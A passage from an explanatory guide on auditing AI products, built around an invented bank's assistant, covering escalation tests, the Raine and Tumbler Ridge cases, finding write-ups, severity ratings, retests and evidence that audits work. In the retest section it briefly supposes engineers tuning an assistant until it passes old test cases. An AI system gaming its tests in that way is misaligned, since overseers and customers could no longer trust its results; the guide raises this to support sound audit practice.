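| Recipient | A trained member of staff on duty | The incident manager on call | A board member or the head of audit, or a regulator if the bank does not act |
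| Time limit | Five minutes | One hour from the first report to containment | A reply within seven days and an outcome within three months |
| Authority | Freeze a payment or call the emergency services | Switch off a feature or the whole assistant | Open an investigation and obtain any record |
| Record | When the customer wrote, when staff answered and what they did | A timeline, the cause and the customers affected | The concern and the decision, in a file that the managers concerned can't open |

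The path that takes a customer's case to staff can work while the path for reporting incidents fails. Suppose the assistant shows a customer somebody else's balance, and a member of staff answers within two minutes, apologises and closes the case. If nobody tells the incident manager, the assistant may make the same mistake with the next customer. Auditors should therefore check that staff who handle customers' cases know how to report an incident.

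### Testing the links and the whole path

Each path has five links: detect, route, receive, act and close. At the bank, the assistant must detect that a customer is in trouble and route the conversation to the right queue. A staff member must then receive it, act on it and close it, which includes calling the customer back if the chat drops.

Suppose auditors run 60 scripted cases of distress or disputed payments. The assistant triggers a hand-off in 54 of them, and 45 of those reach staff within five minutes. Staff take the right action and close the case properly in all 45.

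| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 ÷ 60 | 90% |
| Hand-offs that reach staff in time | 45 ÷ 54 | 83% |
| Whole path | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% |

The product team could truthfully report a 90% success rate and the customer-service department 83%, although a quarter of the customers did not get help in time. With only 60 cases, the true success rate for the whole path could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 85%. Even if each of the five links worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would work only about 77% of the time.

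Auditors can't safely test each link separately and multiply the results, because the cases that reach a later link may be harder than the ones used to test it. If the customer-service department tested its queue on weekday mornings, it might find that 98% of hand-offs arrived in time. Multiplying that by a 90% success rate for the rest of the path would suggest that the whole path works 88% of the time, which may be too high for cases that arrive at other times. The auditors should follow the same cases from start to finish, and use tests of single links to find where cases get lost.

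Suppose the auditors ran 40 of the 60 cases by day and 20 at night. By day, the assistant detected 36, and all 36 reached staff in time. At night it detected 18, but only nine reached staff in time because only one person was covering the queue. Escalation worked in 90% of the daytime cases and 45% of the night ones. A second person on the night shift might fix most of the nine late cases, but better detection would do little for them.

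### Running the tests safely

A scripted crisis can set off a real emergency response, so the auditors should first warn anyone outside the bank who might receive an alert, including the emergency services, any crisis line the bank uses and the emergency contacts on the test accounts. They should also mark each case in the system. Staff shouldn't be able to tell these cases from real ones, as with other seeded cases, so the mark should stay hidden until someone tries to call an ambulance or contact a relative, then appear and stop them. A supervisor who can see every mark should be ready to end the test if real customers start having to wait.

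The bank should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when. Reading a convincing message about suicide is upsetting, so the bank should also tell them soon afterwards that it was a test and make support available.

People with crisis-line experience should help write the scripts, because many customers only hint at what they mean. One might ask how to close all her accounts "so my sister doesn't have to". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying in a long conversation. Some scripts should therefore contain no sentence that is alarming by itself.

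The scripts should also cover the languages that customers use. Suppose 12 of the 60 cases were in Polish or Urdu, and the assistant missed five of them but only one of the 48 in English. Its detection rate would be 98% in English and 58% in the other two languages, a gap hidden by the overall rate of 90%.

The auditors also need ordinary cases to measure false alarms, since an assistant that passed every conversation to staff would detect all 60 crises. Good examples are a customer who writes "these fees are killing me" and one who is closing a dead parent's account. If six of 300 such cases trigger a crisis hand-off, the false-alarm rate is 2%.

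### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It says that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that the last image he uploaded, which showed that he was in danger, received a self-harm score of 0%.

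The parents' figures remain allegations, and OpenAI disputes their account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says the original complaint selectively quoted parts of their son's chats. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it states that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Families were still fighting such cases in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

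Both sides could be right about the numbers, because software can flag hundreds of messages, and a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times, without any person reading the conversation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while disturbing conversations were spreading, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the flags would have missed this gap. To find it, they would sample flagged messages and ask who received each one and what that person did.

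OpenAI has since added parents and chosen contacts to this path. It may notify parents who link their account to a teenager's if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar feature for adults, which the company began offering in May 2026. A user nominates a friend or relative, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may send that person a short notice without any chat details. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

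An auditor could test that target, but should measure the time from the user's message until the friend sees the notice. Even an hour may be too long for someone in immediate danger. The feature also does nothing for adults who never set it up, and it needs enough people to read the flagged chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up.

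OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in the safety of ChatGPT's responses to test cases involving suicide and self-harm after it gave the model more context from earlier conversations. This result does not show whether such cases reach a person.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

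O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had detected the account, and human reviewers had then banned it for breaking the company's rules. They did not refer it to the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time.

How the company reached that decision is in dispute. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff considered a referral and decided the chats did not warrant one. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated a referral. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report,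 the province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

The province also says that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the police would have needed grounds to act on the call, and outsiders can't easily judge how strong those grounds were. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

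When a company has not referred a conversation that led to violence, internal auditors could judge that decision more fairly by hiding the outcome from reviewers. They would mix the conversation with similar ones that led to no violence, remove anything that reveals what happened, and give them all to several trained reviewers. If most reviewers would have referred the conversation under the criteria in place at the time, the company applied its threshold badly. If few would have, the auditors should ask whether the threshold was too high.

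According to O'Leary, the first three links worked, because software detected the account and sent it to people who read it. She also describes a failure at the last link. OpenAI closed the account but discovered the attacker's second account only after the authorities released the attacker's name, even though it had a system for finding banned users who return.

Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reports. According to O'Leary's letter, mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer them. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. It says it would refer the June account under its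 new criteria.

O'Leary dates the work on those criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the attack. If the new criteria were already in use before February, applying them to accounts banned earlier might have led to a referral. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, auditors should check whether anyone has re-examined the cases that narrowly missed the old one.

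OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful to an auditor, that report would need to include how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found credible.

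### Where to set the threshold

People who want companies to escalate more cases argue that a missed threat can lead to deaths, and that the company may be the only one that saw it. Their opponents point to privacy and false alarms. Users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a stranger will read their messages, and some of them have nobody else to tell. An unnecessary police visit can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

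False alarms usually outnumber real cases because real cases are rare. Suppose 50 of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations come from customers at serious risk. An assistant that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations will pass on 45 real cases and about 2,000 false alarms. A more sensitive setting might detect 96% and wrongly flag 5%, which would add three real cases and about 3,000 false alarms.

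Finding three more people in danger is probably worth 3,000 short conversations with bank staff, but not 3,000 police visits. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for asking a colleague to look and a much higher one for contacting anyone outside the company. OpenAI describes an arrangement like this, in which software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it, and serious cases go to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police only if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. This arrangement reduces false reports, but the privacy objection remains because a reviewer has still read the conversation.

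A lower threshold can even make escalation worse. If the bank takes on 3,000 more alarms a month without hiring anyone, the queue will grow and more customers in real danger will wait longer than five minutes.

The bank's managers and board, rather than the auditors, should choose the threshold. The auditors can check that someone with authority made the choice and wrote down the reasons, that the bank measures both missed cases and false alarms, and that different reviewers make similar decisions about the same case.

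### Incident drills and near misses

The auditors can test the incident path with an unannounced drill. With the board's agreement, one of them calls the bank's ordinary customer line at 6.40 on a Friday evening and reports that the assistant has shown her another customer's balance. The auditors plant matching evidence in a test copy of the assistant, and the incident team works on that copy. A controller stops the drill before anyone switches off the live service or notifies a regulator, and cancels it if a real incident occurs.

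Suppose the person who answers logs the call as a complaint, and 50 minutes pass before a colleague recognises it as an incident. The incident manager responds in four minutes and switches off the faulty feature 11 minutes later. The total is 65 minutes, over the one-hour limit. If the drill had begun with a call to the incident manager, the auditors would have measured 15 minutes and concluded that the escalation path worked well.

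Drills are too disruptive to hold often, so auditors should also review near misses, which are failures caught before they did harm. For each one, they ask what caught the failure and whether it would do so again. If an engineer noticed a wrong repayment figure only because she happened to be using the assistant, the bank was lucky and should investigate as thoroughly as if customers had lost money.

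A low number of reported near misses can mean that few occur or that few people report them. Auditors can find out which by looking for unreported near misses in other records, such as records of updates that engineers quickly reversed. Employees are more likely to report mistakes if doing so doesn't get them into trouble. In American aviation, pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

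### Staff concerns

An employee may see that an escalation path is failing and find that their manager doesn't want to know. COSO recommends assigning responsibility for escalation paths that cover AI risks and ethical concerns, and training staff to recognise when to escalate. The path also has to bypass the people the concern is about. If British Columbia's allegation is true, OpenAI's safety staff had already taken their concerns to the company's leaders, so only the board or someone outside the company could have reconsidered the decision.

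AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about failures to report violence. When such concerns appear in the press, auditors should find out whether the employees had first tried an internal channel and, if so, what happened.

The auditors can submit a test concern, with one board member's knowledge, and check how long the bank takes to reply and who opens the file. They should also review real concerns from the past two years, comparing the bank's decision on each with the evidence it had and checking whether the person who raised it later received a worse appraisal or left. If concerns go to the head of audit, someone outside the audit department should do this testing.

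The law sets some minimum standards. Under the EU's whistleblowing directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to let employees report certain dangers anonymously and to give those who do monthly updates.

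### What companies must do for users and report to authorities

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service. California also requires operators to publish their protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. Neither law requires a person to read the conversation, so an operator could comply by displaying a helpline number. Both exempt chatbots used only for customer service, which probably includes the bank's assistant.

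The rules on reporting AI incidents mostly concern powerful models and high-risk uses. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

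The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. This duty will have little effect before December 2027, because the EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk systems until then. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents without undue delay.

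None of these laws requires a company to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning violence. Older laws may matter more to the bank. If it operates in the EU and the assistant reveals a customer's balance to someone else, the bank normally has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the EU's financial-sector rules, it must send a first notification of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the Friday drill, the auditors should therefore check whether the bank recorded becoming aware of the incident when the customer called or 50 minutes later, when somebody recognised it.

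## From test results to an audit opinion

The bank's auditors now have results for all five kinds of control. Before the board can act on them, the auditors have to explain each failure, judge how serious it is and decide what the results mean taken together.

### Writing a finding

The result "45 of 60 customers got help in time" does not show what the bank had promised, why it fell short or who will put it right. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) suggest that auditors document each finding's criterion, condition (what they observed), root cause, effect and priority. The final report must also specify who will deal with the finding and by what date. This is how the auditors might write up the invented bank's escalation path:

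| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | When a customer is in danger or disputes a payment, a trained member of staff answers within five minutes, takes the right action and closes the case. The tolerance is 5%. |
| Condition | In 15 of 60 scripted cases, the customer did not get help in time. The assistant missed six cases, five of them in Polish or Urdu. It passed on the other nine, all at night, but staff answered late. |
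| Cause | One person covers the queue at night. The product team tested detection only in English. Each department measures its own part of the path, and nobody measures the whole. |
| Effect | A customer in danger may wait too long or reach nobody. If 50 customers a month are at serious risk, and their cases resemble the scripted ones, about 12 of them will not get help in time. |
| Rating | High |
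| Agreed actions | The head of customer service puts a second trained person on every night shift by January 11, and a duty manager covers the gap until then. The assistant's owner improves detection in Polish and Urdu by February 1 and reports the whole path's results to the board every month. |
| Closing test | New scripted cases after both changes, with separate samples for nights and for Polish and Urdu |

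Managers often know more than auditors about why something went wrong, and the standards require the two to look for the root cause together. They can do this by repeatedly asking why. Nine cases were late because only one person was on duty. The bank had scheduled only one person because it drew up the rota before it launched the assistant. Nobody changed the rota because nobody was measuring how long customers waited from start to finish. If the auditors had stopped at the first answer, the bank might have hired one more person and had the same problem again when the number of messages grew.

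If managers dispute a finding or the proposed action, the auditors need a set procedure that lets both sides explain their positions. They can attach a statement from each side to the report, which is better than softening the wording until everyone can sign it.

### Rating severity

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on how AI systems affect human rights, divides the severity of a harm into scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope covers how many people it affects, for how long, and how vulnerable they are. The guidance treats probability separately.

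The worst harm from a failure on the escalation path is a death, which is irreversible. The reach is small, perhaps a dozen customers a month, but the likelihood is high because the path failed in a quarter of the tests. The missing notice on the partner's website affects about 2,000 customers a month, but most lose little and the bank can correct the page in a day. If the auditors ranked findings by the number of people affected, the notice would come first.

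Multiplying four scores together could produce the same mistake. A simple rule works better: the bank rates a finding high if it could plausibly cause serious, irreversible harm, however few people it affects. Lesser harm can also deserve a high rating if it happens often and the people affected are unlikely to notice.

The auditors also have to decide whose harm counts when they rate a finding. *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a December 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, suggests defining a high-priority finding as one that could significantly affect the organisation's objectives. That definition can understate harm to customers. For example, wrong refusals save the bank money, at least until a regulator notices. The auditors could rate the harm to customers and the harm to the bank separately and use the higher rating.

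### The results together

| Control | Result | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-stage review | The panel did not review 3 of 12 material changes before release. The product team missed the deadline for 7 of 20 conditions. | Medium | The changes reached customers, but the bank can still review and reverse them. A serious flaw in any of them would raise the rating. |
| Disclosure | The notice was missing in 6 of 300 sessions, all of them among the 60 on the partner's website. | Medium | Many customers miss the notice and the bank may be breaking the law, but each customer suffers little harm and the repair is easy. |
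| Consent | Conversations from 3 of 50 opted-out accounts reached the training export. | Medium | The bank can delete the conversations if it has not yet trained a model on them. If it has, the rating should be high. |
| Accountability and human review | Reviewers missed 18 of 40 planted errors. A colleague could not reconstruct 9 of 60 decisions. | High | Customers regularly lose money they are owed. Few will find out, so the bank is unlikely to repay them. |
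| Escalation | In 15 of 60 cases, the customer did not get help in time. The incident drill took 65 minutes against a limit of 60. | High | A customer could die, and the path fails often. |

A single score would be a poor summary of these results. The panel reviewed 75% of the changes, customers saw the notice in 98% of sessions, and the bank respected 94% of the opt-outs. Reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors, and 75% of the escalations worked. The average is about 79%, but it isn't the rate of anything because it combines changes, sessions, accounts and planted errors. If the panel reviewed every change next year, the average would rise to about 84%, but no customer in danger would get help any sooner.

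One control can make up for another only if it catches the same failures. A good process for disputed refusals would reduce the harm from careless reviews, since some customers would get their money back. But even a perfect notice that the assistant is a machine doesn't help a customer who needs to reach a person at night.

Most published methods avoid averaging test results. Lam and colleagues define audit criteria as a set of conditions, all of which a system must satisfy. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises that one significant problem may make a whole process ineffective even if its other controls seem sound. For audits of very large online platforms, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) calls for a separate conclusion on each legal obligation, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

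### The overall opinion

The standards require an overall conclusion but not a rating scale. If auditors use a scale, they should define each grade before testing. Suppose the bank's board has agreed that one high finding makes the result "unsatisfactory", while medium findings alone make it "needs improvement". The auditors could then write:

"We rate the assistant unsatisfactory because its safeguards do not reliably get help to customers in danger, especially at night, or prevent wrong refusals. Customers using the bank's own four channels learn at the start that they are dealing with a machine. We could not examine what the supplier does with conversations."

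The sentence about the notice is there because auditors must also acknowledge what works. Without it, the board might spend money replacing a good notice.

A different tolerance can change the opinion. Raising the tolerance for escalation from 5% to 10% would make no difference, because the true failure rate is probably at least 15%. But the bank could defend either of two tolerances for the review of refusals. It could require reviewers to miss no more than 5% of planted errors, in which case the review would fail, because they missed 45%. Or it could require that no more than 2% of the refusals customers receive are wrong. The auditors estimate that between about 0.3% and 1.2% are wrong, so the review would pass, and the missing records might justify only a medium rating.

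If the bank had also repaired the escalation path and passed a retest before the audit report came out, the auditors would have had to acknowledge the repair in it. The overall opinion would still have been "unsatisfactory" under the first tolerance, but "needs improvement" under the second.

The first tolerance measures how well the reviewers work. The second is closer to what matters because it measures what customers experience, but meeting it depends on the assistant making few mistakes. If a model update raised the share of wrong drafts from 1.5% to 8%, the same reviewers would let through about 36 wrong refusals in every 1,000 drafts. The board could reasonably adopt both tolerances, as long as it does so before testing.

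### Assurance and its limits

Reasonable assurance is based on more evidence than limited assurance, so it allows firmer wording. The bank's auditors could write "The notice worked on the app" if they had reasonable assurance, but with limited assurance they would write something like "We found nothing to suggest that the notice failed".

One report can give both reasonable and limited assurance. The auditors have 60 clean sessions from each of the bank's own channels, enough for reasonable assurance at a 5% tolerance. Their evidence on consent is weaker. They found no leaks apart from the copying fault, but 47 clean accounts are too few for the same tolerance. They can offer limited assurance that the bank's own systems have no other leak, but no assurance about the supplier's systems.

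Real reports deal with such gaps in different ways. BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025), an audit of the social network X under the EU's platform rules, states that the auditors planned their work to obtain reasonable assurance. The previous year's report, X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), leaves out obligations when the evidence couldn't support any level of assurance. Leaving them out is better than guessing if readers can see which obligations are missing and don't assume that X met them.

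When someone refuses access, auditors must first try to resolve it with managers. If that fails, the head of audit must take it to the board, and the final report must explain the limitation. The Institute of Internal Auditors also tells auditors to consider whether missing evidence is itself a finding. A request to leave something out of the audit, or to finish it sooner, may also count as a limitation.

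"Our work was subject to the information available" is useless to a reader because it doesn't identify what the auditors couldn't check. The bank's auditors could write instead: "On March 3 we asked the supplier to search its systems for 50 marked conversations. It refused on March 20. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether it keeps conversations from customers who opted out."

### When managers accept the risk

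Suppose the head of customer service decides that a second night worker costs too much, since few customers write at night. Managers are entitled to accept some risks, but the head of audit may think this one exceeds what the board has agreed to tolerate. The head of audit should first discuss it with the manager, who may know of a cheaper solution, such as sending night cases to an on-call supervisor. If the two can't agree, the head of audit must raise it with senior management and then, if necessary, with the board.

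The head of audit should record the risk, the manager's reasons, the date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. People tend to think harder about a risk when their name is beside it. Managers can also accept a risk without saying so, by letting a repair deadline pass. In that case, the auditors must get an explanation, and the head of audit must judge whether the delay amounts to accepting too much risk.

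The board makes the final decision, and the standards state that resolving the risk is not the head of audit's job. But the board's decision doesn't make the escalation path work, so the rating stays high. The board also can't authorise the bank to break the law. If it decides to accept slow answers at night, the bank should at least stop promising customers quick answers and show them a crisis line they can call.

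### Closing a finding

In January, the head of customer service sends the auditors a new rota with two names on every night shift. The rota shows the bank's plan, but not that both people came to work or that customers now get an answer within five minutes.

A hypothetical finding from Gomez and colleagues has the same problem. An AI company deletes records of conversations before its investigators can use them, and the remedy includes keeping flagged conversations longer, for instance for 90 days. A new retention policy would not be enough to close the finding. To check that the company keeps the records, an auditor could flag a test conversation and try to retrieve it on day 89.

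The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to confirm that managers have carried out their plans, but lets auditors choose where to do follow-up tests based on risk. A document may be enough to close a minor finding, such as a spelling mistake in a help page, but auditors should close a high-rated finding only after a new test.

The test needs fresh cases because engineers may have adjusted the assistant until it passed the old ones. At a 5% tolerance, the auditors need 59 cases without a failure, all run after the repair. If only a third of those cases, about 20, were at night, a clean result would still be consistent with a 14% failure rate at night. The auditors therefore need 59 cases at night and another 59 in Polish and Urdu. They should spread them over several weeks so that the result doesn't depend on one well-staffed evening.

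Suppose one of the 59 night cases fails. The repair has clearly helped, because a path that still failed a quarter of the time would do this well in only about one in a million 59-case tests. But the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.8%, so the auditors haven't shown that the path meets its tolerance, and the finding stays open.

The next step depends on the cause. If both night workers were on break together, the bank can change the break rules and the auditors can start again with 59 new cases. If the auditors find no cause, they can plan a larger test of 93 new cases that allows one failure. They shouldn't repeat the smaller test until the path passes, because a path that fails 5% of the time has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. The report should state how many retests the auditors ran.

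### Keeping the report internal or publishing a summary

One argument for keeping audit findings secret is that people are more candid in private. A night worker is more likely to admit that she can't keep up if her words won't appear in a newspaper, and auditors may write more bluntly for a board than for the public. Publication can also do direct harm, for example by telling thieves that the bank answers payment disputes slowly at night.

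Lawyers worry that if the bank published a "satisfactory" opinion and a serious failure later came to light, customers could argue that they had relied on the opinion and been misled. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends stating the scope and level of assurance clearly, and considering legal advice before publishing a conclusion. That advice is sensible as long as the lawyers don't rewrite the findings. Keeping the opinion private gives less protection than it may seem to, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, as Cigna's lawsuit shows.

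But customers bear most of the risk and can't judge it without information. Lam and colleagues observe that the results and procedures of most AI audits aren't published, often because of confidentiality agreements, so companies feel little public pressure to change. They want a published report to show at least whether the system met each criterion, the final outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. A summary of an internal audit would still come from the company, but outsiders could compare its specific figures with their own experience, and a regulator could ask to see the evidence.

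Publishing a reduced version is feasible. Google (2024) released a "non-confidential version" of an audit report on YouTube under the EU's platform rules, with results listed article by article. The bank could give its board the full report and publish a summary listing each claim tested, the number of cases and failures, the level of assurance and anything the auditors couldn't examine. It could withhold details that would help a thief until it has fixed the problem, with a limit of perhaps 90 days so that a slow fix doesn't keep them secret indefinitely.

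The bank should commit, before it knows an audit's results, to publishing a summary of them. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to publish only the good ones, and customers would learn very little from them. When a final report contains a significant error, the head of audit must send the correction to everyone who received the original. For a published summary, that means publishing the correction too.

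## What is known about whether these audits work

The invented bank's auditors found serious faults in the assistant. To know whether such audits improve products, someone would also have to find out whether the bank fixed the faults, whether the fixes lasted and whether fewer customers were harmed. Counting findings isn't enough, because the number may fall when a product improves or when auditors look less carefully.

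A company with many AI products could test whether audits work by auditing a random half of them first. Suppose it audits 20 of its 40 products in the first year, and a separate team measures the rate of wrong decisions in all 40 before and after. If the rate falls from 3% to 2% in the audited products and from 3% to 2.8% in the others, the audits probably account for about 0.8 percentage points of the drop, though with only 40 products some of that could be chance. Managers of the other products may also fix problems early because they expect an audit the next year, which would make the audits look less useful than they are.

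Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons because companies rarely publish internal audits. In 2025 Anthropic did publish an internal review of its report on sabotage risk, alongside an outside review by METR. The companies themselves may not know whether their audits work. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack measures of success and external reporting.

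Much of the useful evidence comes from outside auditors, or from fields such as medicine and pollution control. It can show that auditors are able to find faults and that organisations sometimes respond, but not how often internal audits of AI products succeed.

### Finding faults

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch government's external auditor, tested nine algorithms that public bodies used for tasks such as assessing claims for housing benefit. It examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in software that predicted where and when crimes would occur. The court had selected the nine, so the result isn't a failure rate for all Dutch government algorithms.

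In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. More than half of the systems had no risk assessment, and only about 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms. The survey covered a much larger set of systems than the 2022 audit, so it doesn't show whether public bodies repaired the six that had failed. But it suggests that the audit had not made risk assessment routine across the government.

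### Passing a narrow test

New York City's hiring law has produced an unusually large set of published AI audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits and put the results into one dataset. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones.

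The law's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but the law doesn't require employers to act on such a result.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45 ÷ 150 (30%) to 95 ÷ 150 (63%), depending on how many of the 50 the tool selected. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 1.3.

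Using this calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make many of the published ratios unreliable.

The data had other problems. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets employers pool their records, so an employer's audit might include few of its own applicants or none. Another 16% used test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't show how the tool treats people.

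Even a careful audit under this law would leave out a lot. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Men and women could do equally well on that measure even if the employer interviewed only the top 5% of applicants and nearly all of them were men. The law also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy.

It also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that equal impact ratios don't show that a model judges qualifications accurately. Both work for Eticas, which sells bias-auditing software and so would benefit from broader requirements. Two of the researchers on the New York study work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination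 in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

### Following applicants through the whole process

An audit with a wider scope can find problems that do not show up in a single ratio. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a job-matching service run by Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency's staff choose search terms, run them through software from an outside vendor and draw up a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered all seven stages, from the employer's request to the shortlist's delivery, and used about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

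For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. An auditor who looked only at the totals would have found little wrong, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

The audit couldn't establish why. The agency had no records of which search terms its staff had used, and the vendor would not reveal how its software matched candidates to jobs. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. These gaps are useful findings because the agency needs the missing information to examine the process and correct it.

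The results also show how easily an audit could get credit it doesn't deserve. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no record of any attempt to reduce it. If auditors had visited in 2019, they might have claimed credit for the improvement. Part of the fall occurred because the overall shortlisting rate halved, and halving both rates halves the gap.

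The European Union funded the work and limited it to bias. Galdón-Clavell, who founded Eticas, concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously, a service her company sells. The changing gap supports that conclusion, but the audit did not test whether monitoring improves anything, and she does not report that Barcelona Activa made any changes in response.

### Whether organisations fix what auditors find

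Some of the clearest evidence of repairs comes from face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ often misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products after the companies had updated them. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

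This suggests that publicly naming companies led them to fix a measurable fault. However, the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have been improving. Better scores on test photographs also don't show that fewer people were harmed. An internal audit lacks public pressure, so the board has to supply another reason to act.

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) give a rare published account of an audit from inside a company. For 12 months, they observed AstraZeneca, a drug maker with more than 76,000 employees, and interviewed staff as the company prepared for and underwent an audit by an independent party. AstraZeneca's board had published ethics principles for AI in November 2020. The company then let each business area design its own way of following them, set up a board to review high-risk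 uses and commissioned the audit.

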